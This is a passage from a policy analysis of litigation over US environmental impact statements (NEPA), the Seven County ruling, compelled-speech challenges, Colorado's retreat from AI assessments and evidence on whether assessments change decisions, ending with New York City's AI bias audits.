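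### Why the litigation rates seem to disagree

One study found that opponents sue over one in 450 NEPA decisions, and another found that they sue over nearly two-thirds of solar farms. Both figures are reasonable, but they are counts of very different things.

| Study | Decisions or projects counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions, 2001–2013 | About 0.2% drew a lawsuit |
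| Ruple and Race | Final EISs, 2001–2013 | 16% led to a ruling on the EIS |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large energy and transport projects with an EIS, 2010–2018 | 28% drew a lawsuit |
| Resources for the Future | Solar farms with an EIS, 2009–2023 | 12 of 32 drew a lawsuit |
| Resources for the Future | Wind farms with an EIS, 2009–2023 | 8 of 16 drew a lawsuit |
| Resources for the Future | Solar and wind farms with an EA, 2009–2023 | 3 of 28 drew a lawsuit |

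The lowest figure comes from *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020), which divides an average of 115 suits a year by about 51,000 decisions a year. Ruple and Race estimated the number of decisions from the count of EISs, assuming that EISs make up 1% of the total. Most of the 51,000 are categorical exclusions, which people rarely challenge. Adelman and Glicksman put suits over exclusions at fewer than 15 a year.

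The top tier attracts far more litigation. In the Breakthrough Institute's collection of more than 1,400 cases, EISs account for 37% of district court rulings, although they are about 1% of reviews. An EIS was therefore nearly 60 times as likely as a smaller review to end in a ruling.

Even among EISs, the litigation rate depends on what a study counts. The 16% in Ruple and Race includes only EISs that a judge ruled on, and leaves out suits that the parties settled or dropped. Bennon and Wilson counted any pre-construction suit they could find, but looked only at large infrastructure. Eleven of their 100 litigated projects faced claims under other laws but not under NEPA, so 25% of all the projects they studied faced a NEPA claim.

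The findings on solar farms are the hardest to reconcile. Bennon and Wilson found suits against 64% of them, while *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study by the economic research institute Resources for the Future, found suits against 38%. The difference in period probably explains much of the gap. In 2010 and 2011 the Bureau of Land Management rushed a group of "fast track" projects through review so that they could qualify for federal stimulus money, and opponents challenged ten of the solar projects and three of the wind projects. Suits against the bureau's solar approvals then almost stopped. Bennon and Wilson's sample ends in 2018, so it includes the early suits but only part of the quieter period that followed. The samples are also small enough for a few projects to move the rate by ten points.

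Each side in the debate over NEPA has a fair complaint about the other's statistics. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports permitting reform, accepts the data from studies that found little litigation but argues that they support reform. Bennon and Wilson explain that a litigation rate that includes tens of thousands of minor approvals reveals little about how often pipelines are challenged. On the other side, Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), a critique of a report on NEPA litigation, objects to studying only projects that ended up in court. Such a sample can show how long suits last, but not how often they happen or how the projects would have fared without them.

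### Who wins, and how long it takes

Agencies win most cases. In Ruple and Race's data, the government won 63% of the outcomes and lost 19%, and the remaining 18% were neutral, usually settlements. Without the neutral results, the government won 77% and lost 23%. That loss rate is close to the Breakthrough Institute's finding that courts identified a legal flaw and ordered the agency to repair it in 26% of rulings.

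Outcomes varied widely with the administration and with the party of the president who had appointed the judge. In the district court cases that Adelman and Glicksman studied, federal agencies won 61% under George W. Bush and 80% under Barack Obama. Under Bush, challengers won 48% of cases before Democratic appointees and 31% before Republican appointees. Under Obama, the figures were 24% and 14%. Agencies may have written better studies under Obama, or the strongest complaints may have ended in negotiation. But an agency can't fully predict from the quality of its study whether the study will survive in court.

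Courts found only 6.9% of final EISs inadequate from 2005 to 2013, according to Ruple and Race, but a suit can delay a project even if the agency wins. Adelman and Glicksman found that the median case took 23 months, and 18 months when the government won. About a tenth lasted more than five years. If 1,000 large projects faced the 28% litigation rate and challengers won 26% of the cases, agencies would have to redo about 73 studies. Another 207 projects would spend a year or two in litigation but keep their approvals.

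It isn't clear how much these lawsuits delay construction. Resources for the Future compared the time from approval to operation for renewable projects and found almost no difference, 41.2 months with a suit and 40.9 without. But challenged wind farms took about 16 months longer than unchallenged ones, while challenged solar farms were about 15 months faster. The solar result probably arose because fast-track projects were both the most likely to be sued and in the greatest hurry to build, since their loan guarantees depended on an early start. Four of the 12 challenged solar farms were already producing power before the appeals courts ruled.

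Lawsuits contributed to the end of three renewable projects and significantly delayed six more, so an average across all projects understates the harm to the developers of those nine.

### Real duties and defensive documents

Opponents can use the threat of litigation to win concessions. The developer of the Panoche Valley solar farm in California won in the district court but still agreed with three environmental groups to shrink the project, reportedly because further suits could have delayed or stopped it. Two other solar developers agreed to pay for research on endangered species. A judge required the Bureau of Land Management to redo its impact statement and its study of protected species for the Searchlight wind farm in Nevada, and the project never went ahead.

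The decline in suits after the fast-track wave may also be partly a success. Resources for the Future suggests two explanations, and the data fit both. Developers may have learned to consult tribes and local groups earlier and to avoid sensitive habitat, in which case the threat of suits made the reviews better. Or opponents may have given up suing because they kept losing, in which case the threat had worn off.

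Fear of lawsuits leads agencies to write overlong documents. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long. Only six exceeded 85 pages. Bennon and Wilson attribute the growth since then to how judges read these documents. Courts tend to accept an agency's judgement on a subject it has studied but are much less forgiving about a subject it left out, so opponents look for omissions.

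Fear of a lawsuit can determine a project's tier. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson describe, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above a project's likely environmental impact when deciding whether it needed an EIS. Some projects therefore get a longer study because neighbours oppose them than equally harmful projects that nobody has noticed.

Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, also found that aversion to litigation caused delay and unwieldy documents at the Forest Service. But after studying more than 41,000 of its decisions, they attributed many delays to tight budgets, staff turnover, slow applicants and other laws. The level of review, type of activity, region and starting year together explained only a quarter of the variation in how long decisions took. Abolishing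 lawsuits would probably shorten some documents but not make most decisions fast.

Writing assessments faster may also invite more lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that agencies that finished their EISs quickly tended to be sued more often. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years per EIS and faced 1.4 times its proportional share of EIS litigation, while the Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and faced 0.3 times its share. With so few agencies, the relationship wasn't statistically significant, and forest projects attract different opponents from highway projects. The fast-track solar projects are better evidence, because the challengers complained that the rush had led to inadequate studies and poor consultation with tribes.

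### The Seven County ruling

In May 2025 the Supreme Court tried to reduce the pressure on agencies to write long assessments as a defense against lawsuits. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had produced an environmental impact statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found it inadequate, partly because the Board hadn't fully studied the additional oil drilling at the start of the journey and the refining at the end.

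The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the lower court had failed to give the Board the deference it was due, and that NEPA did not require the Board to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The other three agreed with the result in a separate opinion by Justice Sotomayor.

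Under the ruling, a judge also doesn't always have to cancel an approval while the agency fixes a flawed study, according to *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. This may matter as much as the deference, because challengers have long relied on delay for much of their bargaining power.

Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the Court fundamentally changed how judges review an EIS. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomed the decision, notes that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger before. The change is in the instructions to lower courts, where challengers used to win.

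Two weeks later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided an early test of the ruling, a challenge to the Willow oil project in Alaska. It found that the Bureau of Land Management had not properly explained how it chose among the alternatives. The court sent the decision back to the bureau but left the project's approval in force. Challengers can evidently still win by showing a gap in an agency's reasoning, but winning may no longer stop the project. The win rates above all predate the ruling, so they probably overstate a challenger's chances today.

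### Suits over AI assessments

The Court's reason for deferring to agencies doesn't apply well to AI. The Surface Transportation Board had expertise and would not own the railway. Under most AI laws, the employer that wants to use a hiring screen writes the assessment, so a judge who deferred to the assessment would be deferring to an interested party. Courts should respect a deployer's reasonable choice of test method, but they have no reason to assume that the deployer's conclusion is right.

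The scale is different too. If deployers filed 10,000 full assessments a year and a fifth led to suits, courts would get 2,000 new cases annually, 17 times the annual average for NEPA suits in Ruple and Race's data. The actual rate would probably be much lower, because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. The suits would then cluster around well-known companies, much as NEPA suits cluster around public land.

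A closed list of required facts would limit both the number of suits and the padding in assessments. A court would check whether the assessment gives the error rate for each group, the number of people below the cut-off and the time recruiters spend on each application, and whether records support those figures. Requiring employers to consider "all relevant impacts" instead would encourage boilerplate. However, employers would not have to report a danger missing from the list, so a regulator would need the power to add items.

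The remedy should also match the defect. If the employer left out one group's error rate, a judge could give it 60 days to run the test. If the employer never wrote an assessment, the judge could stop it from using the ranking until it wrote one. Pausing software is usually much cheaper than stopping a half-built railway, though a hospital or a benefits office might need time to arrange a substitute.

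A short deadline for suing would do little harm if the assessment is public. Challengers filed 22 of 27 federal cases against renewable projects within 120 days of the agency's decision, according to Resources for the Future. But those challengers had followed the projects for years. For AI, the deadline should be counted from the day the deployer publishes the assessment, and there should be no deadline if it publishes nothing.

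### When a duty to assess counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. An impact assessment law requires a company to write a document, so the company can argue that the requirement itself is unconstitutional.

Whether a disclosure duty survives a lawsuit depends largely on what the company has to write. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the state can fairly easily require businesses to include factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. If a law instead makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and few laws meet that standard.

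*NetChoice v. Bonta* shows how an assessment can cross that line. In 2022 California passed a law on the design of online services that children are likely to use. Before launching a new feature, a business had to write a report on how the feature might harm children, including whether it could expose them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The attorney general could demand the report, but the public could not see it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

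In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking California's report requirement. It reasoned that the state was in effect using businesses as censors, because they would have to form and express opinions about which content might harm children, and then restrict what children could see based on those opinions. Keeping the reports confidential didn't solve this, because the companies still had to write them for the government. The court also thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer filters.

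The same ruling sent the challenge to the rest of the law back to the trial judge, who blocked the whole law in March 2025. California appealed.

California's defenders argued that companies routinely write risk reports for governments, about chemicals, medicines and their own finances, and that these are not generally treated as an attack on free speech. The Ninth Circuit partly accepted this. It indicated that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, and that the problem with California's requirement was its focus on speech the state disliked. A month later, the court applied similar reasoning in the social media company X's challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

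The four hypothetical deployments would therefore face different risks in court:

- The benefits agency has no case, because a government can tell its own agencies what to write.
- The employer would struggle to object to reporting how many applicants fall below the cut-off, since that is a fact about its own conduct. It would have a better argument against having to declare whether its ranking is "fair".
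- The online shop could most easily object if it had to assess whether its chatbot might expose users to harmful ideas. A duty to report how often the chatbot misstates the refund policy would be much safer.
- The document search would raise the question only if the law required more than a register entry.

Legislators can reduce the legal risk by asking for counts, test results and descriptions of procedures. A full assessment should also conclude whether to go ahead, change or stop, but requiring that conclusion is more open to legal challenge because it is a judgement. A severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part, would at least preserve the duty to report test results if the duty to give a conclusion were struck down.

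### How Colorado gave up its assessments

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in consequential decisions. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to assess each one every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its performance and limitations, the known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them. The law also required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and only the attorney general could enforce it.

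Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with stated reservations. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would burden developers, and that the bill defined discrimination by results, regardless of intent. He asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado, arguing among other things that the law would force it to change what its AI said to fit the state's views on discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

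In May 2026, before any of the law's duties had taken effect, the legislature replaced the annual assessments with notices and a route to human review. No court had ruled that the assessments were unconstitutional. The suit probably added to the pressure to act, but it can't be the only cause, because legislators had been trying to rewrite the law for two years before xAI sued.

There are good reasons to prefer the replacement. A notice is short and factual, so it is cheaper to produce and easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge. It also goes to the person with the most at stake, whereas under the 2024 law an applicant had no right to see the employer's assessment and might have gained nothing from it.

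But a right to appeal corrects only the errors people appeal against. In the earlier example, the hiring screen ranked 29,000 applicants too low for anyone to read, and about 725 of them were suitable. If 1% of the 29,000 asked for a human review, and suitable applicants were no more likely to ask than the others, the recruiters would find about seven of the 725. If suitable applicants were five times as likely to ask, the recruiters would find about 36. An assessment with a blind check would reveal the scale of the problem after 240 applications, and the employer could then change the cut-off for everyone.

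The appeals would still provide some evidence about the ranking. Recruiters reversing 10% of the decisions they reviewed would be a strong sign that it was faulty. A legislator who can't pass a full assessment duty could at least require employers to publish the number of appeals and reversals, which is factual and takes minutes to compile.

### Choosing who enforces the duty

Colorado kept its attorney general as the enforcer. NEPA relies heavily on private lawsuits, and the EU relies heavily on regulators that can demand documents. Each approach protects some duties better than others.

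| Enforcer | Duties it protects best | Duties it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Private challengers | Publishing an assessment and including every required fact | Screening records, register entries and other papers that outsiders never see |
| Attorney general alone | Duties whose breach harms many people or involves a clear lie | Routine paperwork at ordinary firms, and any duty that a particular attorney general opposes |
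| Inspecting regulator | Keeping records, running tests and choosing the right tier | Duties of powerful public bodies, and nearly everything if the regulator loses its budget |

Private suits can enforce the duty even when the government doesn't want to, which is valuable when the deployer is a government agency. The benefits agency's claimants could sue over a missing assessment even if the governor liked the fraud system. But a plaintiff has to know about the breach and have standing. In federal court, standing requires a concrete harm beyond the missing document. State courts can be more flexible about standing.

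Damages would strongly affect whether people sue and how employers write their assessments. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation. At that rate, an employer with 30,000 applicants could owe $30 million for one defective assessment. That sum would attract lawyers, but it would also lead the employer to have its own lawyers write every future assessment as defensively as possible. If challengers could win only their legal fees and an order to fix the document, fewer would sue and employers would have less reason to pad the text.

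An attorney general can pick the worst cases and settle them consistently. But the office also has to handle fraud, pollution and consumer complaints, so it will mostly learn about AI from complaints, and it is unlikely to get one about a landlord choosing the wrong tier for its repair software. Even the 2024 Colorado law, which let the attorney general ask for any deployer's assessment, didn't require deployers to file them routinely.

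Regulators can inspect deployers without waiting for a complaint. Suppose a regulator visits 5% of the 10,000 deployers that owe full assessments, and each visit takes two inspectors two days. The visits would take 2,000 working days, or about nine full-time inspectors. With a 5% chance of a visit, the fine for skipping a $40,000 assessment would have to exceed $800,000 to deter a deployer that cared only about money. Smaller fines could be enough if the regulator targeted its visits, for example by starting with deployers that have filed nothing even though their vendors report many users.

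A combination would cover most of the gaps. Inspectors could check the tier, the tests and the unpublished records. Private groups could sue when a deployer, especially a public one, fails to publish an assessment or leaves out a required fact. The usual remedy would be a corrected document. The attorney general could handle deliberate falsehoods, where large penalties make sense. The state would have to pay for the inspectors every year, though, and a legislature that has lost interest in the duty can cut their budget without repealing the law.

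## Whether environmental assessments change decisions

A legislature that pays for inspectors will eventually ask whether the assessments change anything. Environmental law offers more than fifty years of evidence, but much of the research examines whether agencies followed the procedure rather than what difference it made. *From procedural to transformative* (Caro-Gonzalez, Nita and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 280 publications on the effectiveness of environmental assessment and found that procedure was still a prominent focus. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) reports that most studies either collect experts' impressions or examine only a dozen or two of the thousands of impact statements that US agencies have written.

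### Four effects and how to measure them

Suppose a company wants to build 60 wind turbines near a cliff where eagles nest. An assessment could affect the project in four ways. The agency could refuse permission, or approve a smaller farm further from the cliff. It could approve all 60 turbines with a safeguard, such as switching off the nearest ones during nesting season. Or the company, knowing it will have to write an assessment, could keep its turbines away from the cliff in its first plan.

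| Effect | How to measure it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Count the refused applications | Projects that developers withdrew or never proposed |
| Alteration | Compare the first proposal with the approved project | The reason for the change |
| Safeguards | List the conditions of approval, then visit the site | Whether the developer would have taken the same measures anyway |
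| Design in advance | Compare projects that face an assessment with similar projects that don't | Other differences between the two groups |

Changes that companies make before they apply are the hardest to measure because the worse plan may never have been written down. For example, 100 companies might all build near eagle nests if no assessment were required. Because of the requirement, 60 choose better sites before they apply, and officials make 20 of the other 40 move. A researcher who compares applications with approvals will count 20 changes, although the requirement caused 80. If companies then learn to anticipate officials' objections and 90 choose better sites in advance, officials will move only five, which is still half of the rest. The researcher will report that assessments have lost most of their effect, although they now change 95 sites.

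Comparing projects just above and just below a size threshold doesn't solve this, because some developers shrink their projects to stay below it, as the owners of English solar farms did. A better method would be to compare developers' dated drawings from before and after a government introduces an assessment duty, but companies have little reason to share them.

Even when a decision visibly changes after an assessment, the cause may be something else, such as a budget cut. Research on health impact assessments, a related method for judging how plans affect people's health, has examined this more directly. *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making* covered 47 assessments in Australia and New Zealand between 2005 and 2009. Participants in 29 of them reported changes to a decision, and none reported that the assessment had stopped or postponed one. When the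 researchers asked whether the same changes would have happened without the assessment, 10 of 43 respondents said yes.

Such answers are only opinions, often from people who worked on the assessment and would like it to have mattered. People who took part in the same assessment may also disagree, as *Evaluating the impact of equity focused health impact assessment* found in three Australian cases. A wider reorganisation of the health system also substantially changed two of the three plans, which made it very hard to tell what the assessments had contributed. Still, asking people whether an assessment made a difference is better than crediting it with every later change.

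### How often the answer is no

In most of the places researchers have examined, governments rarely reject projects that undergo environmental assessment. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) covers 68 recent statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Governments had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4% and were still considering the rest, so they had rejected about one in 20 of the projects they had decided on.

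Spain refused far more in a mass review of renewable energy. Under a 2020 decree, many projects had to obtain an environmental decision by 25 January 2023 or lose their rights to connect to the grid. The environment ministry, MITECO, handled those above 50 megawatts and those that crossed a regional border. It approved 154 of 202 projects, refused 36 (19% of those it decided) and shelved 12. According to PV Tech's *Spain authorises 25GW of solar PV capacity*, all the projects in Catalonia and Cantabria were wind farms and failed, while all those in Extremadura and Murcia were solar and passed.

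One reason for the difference is probably that Spanish assessments have more influence on decisions. A speaker at a March 2023 hearing in the Congreso de los Diputados (2023), the lower house of parliament, explained that the procedure starts from the principle that projects with severe effects don't get approval. But the deadline may also have raised the number of refusals. A developer about to lose its grid connection has no reason to hold back a poor plan, whereas in a normal year it might withdraw the plan and improve it.

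A low refusal rate doesn't show whether an assessment system is very effective or useless. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the rate could be low because developers drop their worst projects early, knowing an assessment would expose them, or because the people who write the statements are reluctant to find serious harm.

The United States has some clear cases of cancelled projects. In *NEPA Success Stories*, the first chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality recalls the Cross-Florida Barge Canal, which the Army Corps of Engineers had begun building in 1964. The council studied the likely damage to the ecology of northern Florida, and President Nixon halted the canal in 1971. A collection of success stories can't show how common such cases are. It is also doubtful how much the impact statement contributed to this decision, since the decisive study came from the president's own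 advisers.

### Changes between the proposal and the approval

Projects are changed much more often than they are refused. According to MITECO, three in four of the approved Spanish projects, or about 115, changed before approval by taking up less land or installing less equipment. The ministry refused 36 others, so roughly four in five of the projects it decided on were either changed or refused.

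These figures come from a press release by the ministry that reviewed the projects, and they don't include the size of the cuts. Developers may also have planned for the cuts. A company that wants 300 hectares of panels and expects to lose a quarter of its land has a reason to apply for 400. If the review then cut the project to 300, it would count as modified even though the company got the area it wanted.

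Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) searched 108 United States environmental impact statement processes over 22 years for changes that agencies credited to public comments. Their paper, *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental decisions under NEPA*, is the largest recent US count of such changes.

| Change | Processes with the change | Agency credited public comments |
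|---|---|---|
| Altered the alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Altered the safeguards | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Chose a new preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

Some percentages in the study's abstract conflict with these counts or with each other. The abstract reports that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases but to changes in alternatives in 64%, and the first figure should be at least as high as the second. It also gives 11% for new preferred alternatives, but the count is 21 of 104, or 20%. The counts are safer to rely on, and they imply that agencies credited comments with some change in at least 69 of the 108 cases.

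The separate rows are less reliable than that total. Kanatas and Smith (2016) explain in *Clouded Heart of NEPA* that the distinction between an alternative and a safeguard is unclear, and that courts, commenters and even the Council on Environmental Quality routinely confuse the two. If an agency moves six turbines away from the eagles, one researcher might record the change as a new alternative and another as a safeguard.

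A more serious problem is that the measure relies on the agencies' own explanations. An agency has good reason to credit the public, because that shows a judge it listened. Its engineers may already have planned a change that also appears in one of 500 letters. Agencies credited comments for every change to safeguards, which is hard to believe as a complete explanation because cost and engineering usually play some part. If the share of changes that would have happened anyway were the same as in the health study, comments would still have made the difference in half of all the processes (about 53 of the 69 in which agencies altered the alternatives).

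Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, used a different method and got a much more discouraging result. They collected the draft statement, the public comments and the final statement for 27 water and energy projects in California, and used software to sort the sentences by subject, such as water, air, habitat or climate change. They reasoned that if agencies had taken the comments seriously, the final statements would devote more of their text to the subjects the public cared about. The typical final statement was 23 pages longer than the draft, but they found no substantive shift in the share of text on each subject.

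The two studies can both be right, because the amount of text about a subject is a poor measure of what an agency decided. An agency could cut the wind farm from 60 turbines to 40 without changing the length of the section on birds. Ulibarri and colleagues partly concede this when they distinguish the breadth of attention from its depth. But their result does count against the idea that public comments regularly bring neglected subjects to light.

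Older American studies disagree too. According to Emerson and colleagues, Ginger and Mohai analyzed several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had little effect on agencies' decisions. Ruple and Capone looked at 16 oil and gas projects and found that the expected environmental damage fell substantially between the draft and the final statement. Emerson and colleagues point out that Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency that studies an oil project also decides on it. An assessment may well have more influence when the people who write it work for the decision-maker. But 16 projects are too few to prove this, and the agency that forecasts the damage also wants credit for reducing it.

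### Safeguards that make a harm "not significant"

Assessments produce many safeguards, at least on paper. In about 13 of the statements that Singh and colleagues read, assessors had rated each harm before and after the promised safeguards. They proposed safeguards for 447 significant harms and concluded that 425 would no longer be significant. This could be the best evidence that assessment works, since developers promised to fix 95% of the significant harms they had found. It could also show that assessors treat a harm as resolved once a safeguard is promised.

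The details favour the second explanation. Singh and colleagues found no statement that examined both how well the safeguards would work and how uncertain that was. In the typical jurisdiction, between 5% and 11% of the measures contained words such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether anyone would carry them out. Nine statements concerned mines that risked leaking acid into nearby water. Most covered no more than four years after the mine closed, although such leaks can last for decades or centuries. Only one covered a period that matched the research.

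*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Clarke Murray et al., 2018), a smaller Canadian study, found the same pattern in how assessors decide what counts as significant. It reviewed ten assessments from British Columbia, which very rarely found significant harm. The assessors used a numerical threshold for fewer than 10% of the things they were supposed to protect, and relied mostly on reasoned argument for the rest. Whenever a project exceeded a threshold, they still called the harm insignificant. They argued that the effect was local or temporary, that the model was uncertain, or that the area was already over the limit, or they switched to a less strict threshold.

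Any one of these arguments might be correct. A brief rise in river sediment, for example, may do no lasting damage. But if the assessors had weighed the evidence neutrally, they should still have judged at least a few of the excesses significant. Hegmann (2019), in a critique of the study, objected among other things that it ignored the government's regulators, who make their own assessment. Clarke Murray's team then compared the regulators' conclusions with the developers' reports and found that they agreed on significance in 93% to 95% of cases. The regulators may have checked the reports and found them sound, or may have had no other information. The team believes the second explanation, and argues that the conflict of interest lies in the system rather than in dishonest individuals.

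In *Decision-making Processes for Projects Requiring Environmental Impact Assessment*, Dresner and Gilbert (1999) interviewed participants in decisions on major installations in six western European countries. These participants, too, criticised the assessments for their lack of independence.

### Whether the forecasts came true

A forecast can improve a decision only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. A 1987 audit compared 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements, chosen to represent a cross-section of projects, with what had happened. Relatively few forecasts were inaccurate, and the auditor found even fewer effects that nobody had predicted. But only 30% of the outcomes, about 72, were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague.

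For instance, "Traffic on Mill Road will rise by 400 lorries a day" would help an official choose between two routes, but "Traffic may increase during construction" would not, because it is true of nearly every project. The audit had to rely on whatever data had survived, and the impact statements it covered date from NEPA's first two decades, so the proportions may be different today. But Singh and colleagues found similar vagueness in statements from the 2010s.

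An accurate forecast doesn't show that an assessment influenced the decision, because an agency can predict a harm correctly and still approve the project unchanged. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. For example, a company warned that its turbines will kill eagles may move the turbines, and then no eagles die. Auditors should therefore compare the outcome with a forecast for the project as built, which many impact statements don't include.

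### A duty to study and a duty to mitigate

NEPA requires agencies only to study a project's harms. The Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that the act creates no court-enforceable duty to protect the environment, as Nelson explains in *Pluralism and the Environment Revisited*. According to Kanatas and Smith, the Court does require an impact statement to discuss possible safeguards, because its account of a project's effects would otherwise be incomplete.

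The California Environmental Quality Act goes further. It applies to projects that state and local agencies carry out or approve, and it bars an agency from approving a project with significant harms if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce them. What is feasible depends partly on cost, time and technology. If significant harm remains after every feasible step, the agency can still approve the project, but it must explain in writing which benefits outweigh the harm. It must also set up a programme to monitor the safeguards it has required.

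Suppose a new road would bring heavy noise to 200 homes, and a $3 million barrier would halve it. If no other law requires the barrier, a federal agency under NEPA can describe it, note the cost and build the road without it. A California agency would have to build the barrier unless it could show that the $3 million cost made the barrier infeasible. Residents could challenge a finding of infeasibility in court, whereas under NEPA they could only challenge the quality of the description.

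There is very little evidence on how much more the Californian duty does, though it seems obvious that it should do more. Nearly all of the 27 projects that Ulibarri and colleagues studied had one document written for both NEPA and the Californian law, and the rest added a Californian supplement. The emphasis of the text still didn't shift between the draft and final versions. However, the study had no comparison group under NEPA alone, and it didn't count safeguards. In Singh and colleagues' sample, California's statements reported about as few significant harms as those from the other six jurisdictions, but with only seven to 11 statements from each place, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

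Spain's review is the most encouraging evidence for duties with consequences. Most of its approvals came with binding conditions, and a project that doesn't meet them can't get the other permits it needs. The high rate of modification fits the idea that developers change more when the assessor can say no. But Spain also differs from the United States in its courts, its politics and the pressure of that deadline, so the high rate can't be attributed to the law alone. A fairer test would compare solar farms on federal land on either side of the California-Nevada border, where the terrain is similar but projects in California more often have to satisfy both the federal and the California law. A researcher could count the safeguards required by each approval and check how many are in place.

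Because a duty to mitigate applies only to significant harms, a developer can escape it by arguing that a harm isn't significant. The habits of the British Columbia assessors would therefore do more damage under a law like California's, where somebody has to pay for a noise barrier only if the noise is judged significant. The legislature can limit this by setting some thresholds itself, such as a decibel level at the nearest home, and by requiring evidence that a safeguard works in similar conditions before accepting it as a solution.

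### The charge that assessment is paperwork

Critics of NEPA have long called it a paperwork statute, and considerable evidence supports them. Courts can't enforce its goals. Few projects are refused in most of the places studied, and assessors usually conclude that promised safeguards will deal with the serious harms. Better reports don't seem to lead to more changes either. *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries*, a 1999 study by Barker and Wood, found that the share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96. Several projects changed because of their assessments, but the number and importance of the changes showed no trend.

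Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed the research and concluded that assessments play only a limited role in decisions about project approval and design. They blame this mainly on assessors producing information and then leaving others to use it or not. Much writing on the subject assumes that officials with accurate predictions will choose the best option, and Ortolano and Shepard (1995) report the objection that this ignores politics. For example, a governor who has promised 2,000 construction jobs may approve a project even if its assessment predicts damage to wetlands.

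Defenders reply that assessment influences projects earlier than the critics look, before the draft is published. An agency's biologists and engineers may argue for a year about where a road should go, and the draft then contains only the routes that survived. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Hansen and colleagues, which found that the finished statement had little effect on the final decision but that the working group formed to prepare it did influence the outcome. Ortolano and Shepard also count better coordination among the parties as a benefit of assessment. On this view, the flat trend in Europe could even be good news, if developers were making more of their changes before they wrote the report.

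This reply is plausible, but it can explain any result. Changes to a project after the draft count as evidence that the assessment worked, and so does the absence of changes, because the assessment could have worked earlier. Cashmore and colleagues similarly suggest, as a hypothesis, that assessment helps the environment more than people usually assume by gradually changing companies and bureaucracies. Emerson and colleagues report that practitioners consistently consider the process valuable, but surveys can't settle the matter because those practitioners earn their living from the process.

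The early changes depend on the assessment starting early. GAO (1977) urged federal agencies to finish their impact statements at the planning stage, before they had committed to a project. An engineer can move a road on a map in an afternoon, but once the agency has bought the land and signed the contracts, moving it could cost millions, and the assessor will be under pressure to find the chosen route acceptable.

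A government could reveal early changes at little cost by requiring each developer to keep a dated copy of its first serious design and to list what it changed before applying, and why. Developers might invent a bad first design to look responsible later, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the records against emails and invoices. With a few hundred honest records, researchers could finally count the changes developers made before anyone objected, such as moving a turbine.

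## What AI and privacy assessments have changed

Researchers who want to know whether AI assessments change decisions first have to find the assessments. This has been difficult even in New York City and Canada, which have two of the oldest duties to assess AI and publish the results. When an assessment is missing, outsiders usually can't tell whether the deployer broke the rules or the rules never applied to it.

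### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. This "bias audit" is much narrower than an impact assessment, because it doesn't assess whether the ranking is accurate or whether the employer has better alternatives. But it is one of the few published tests that a law has required of private employers.

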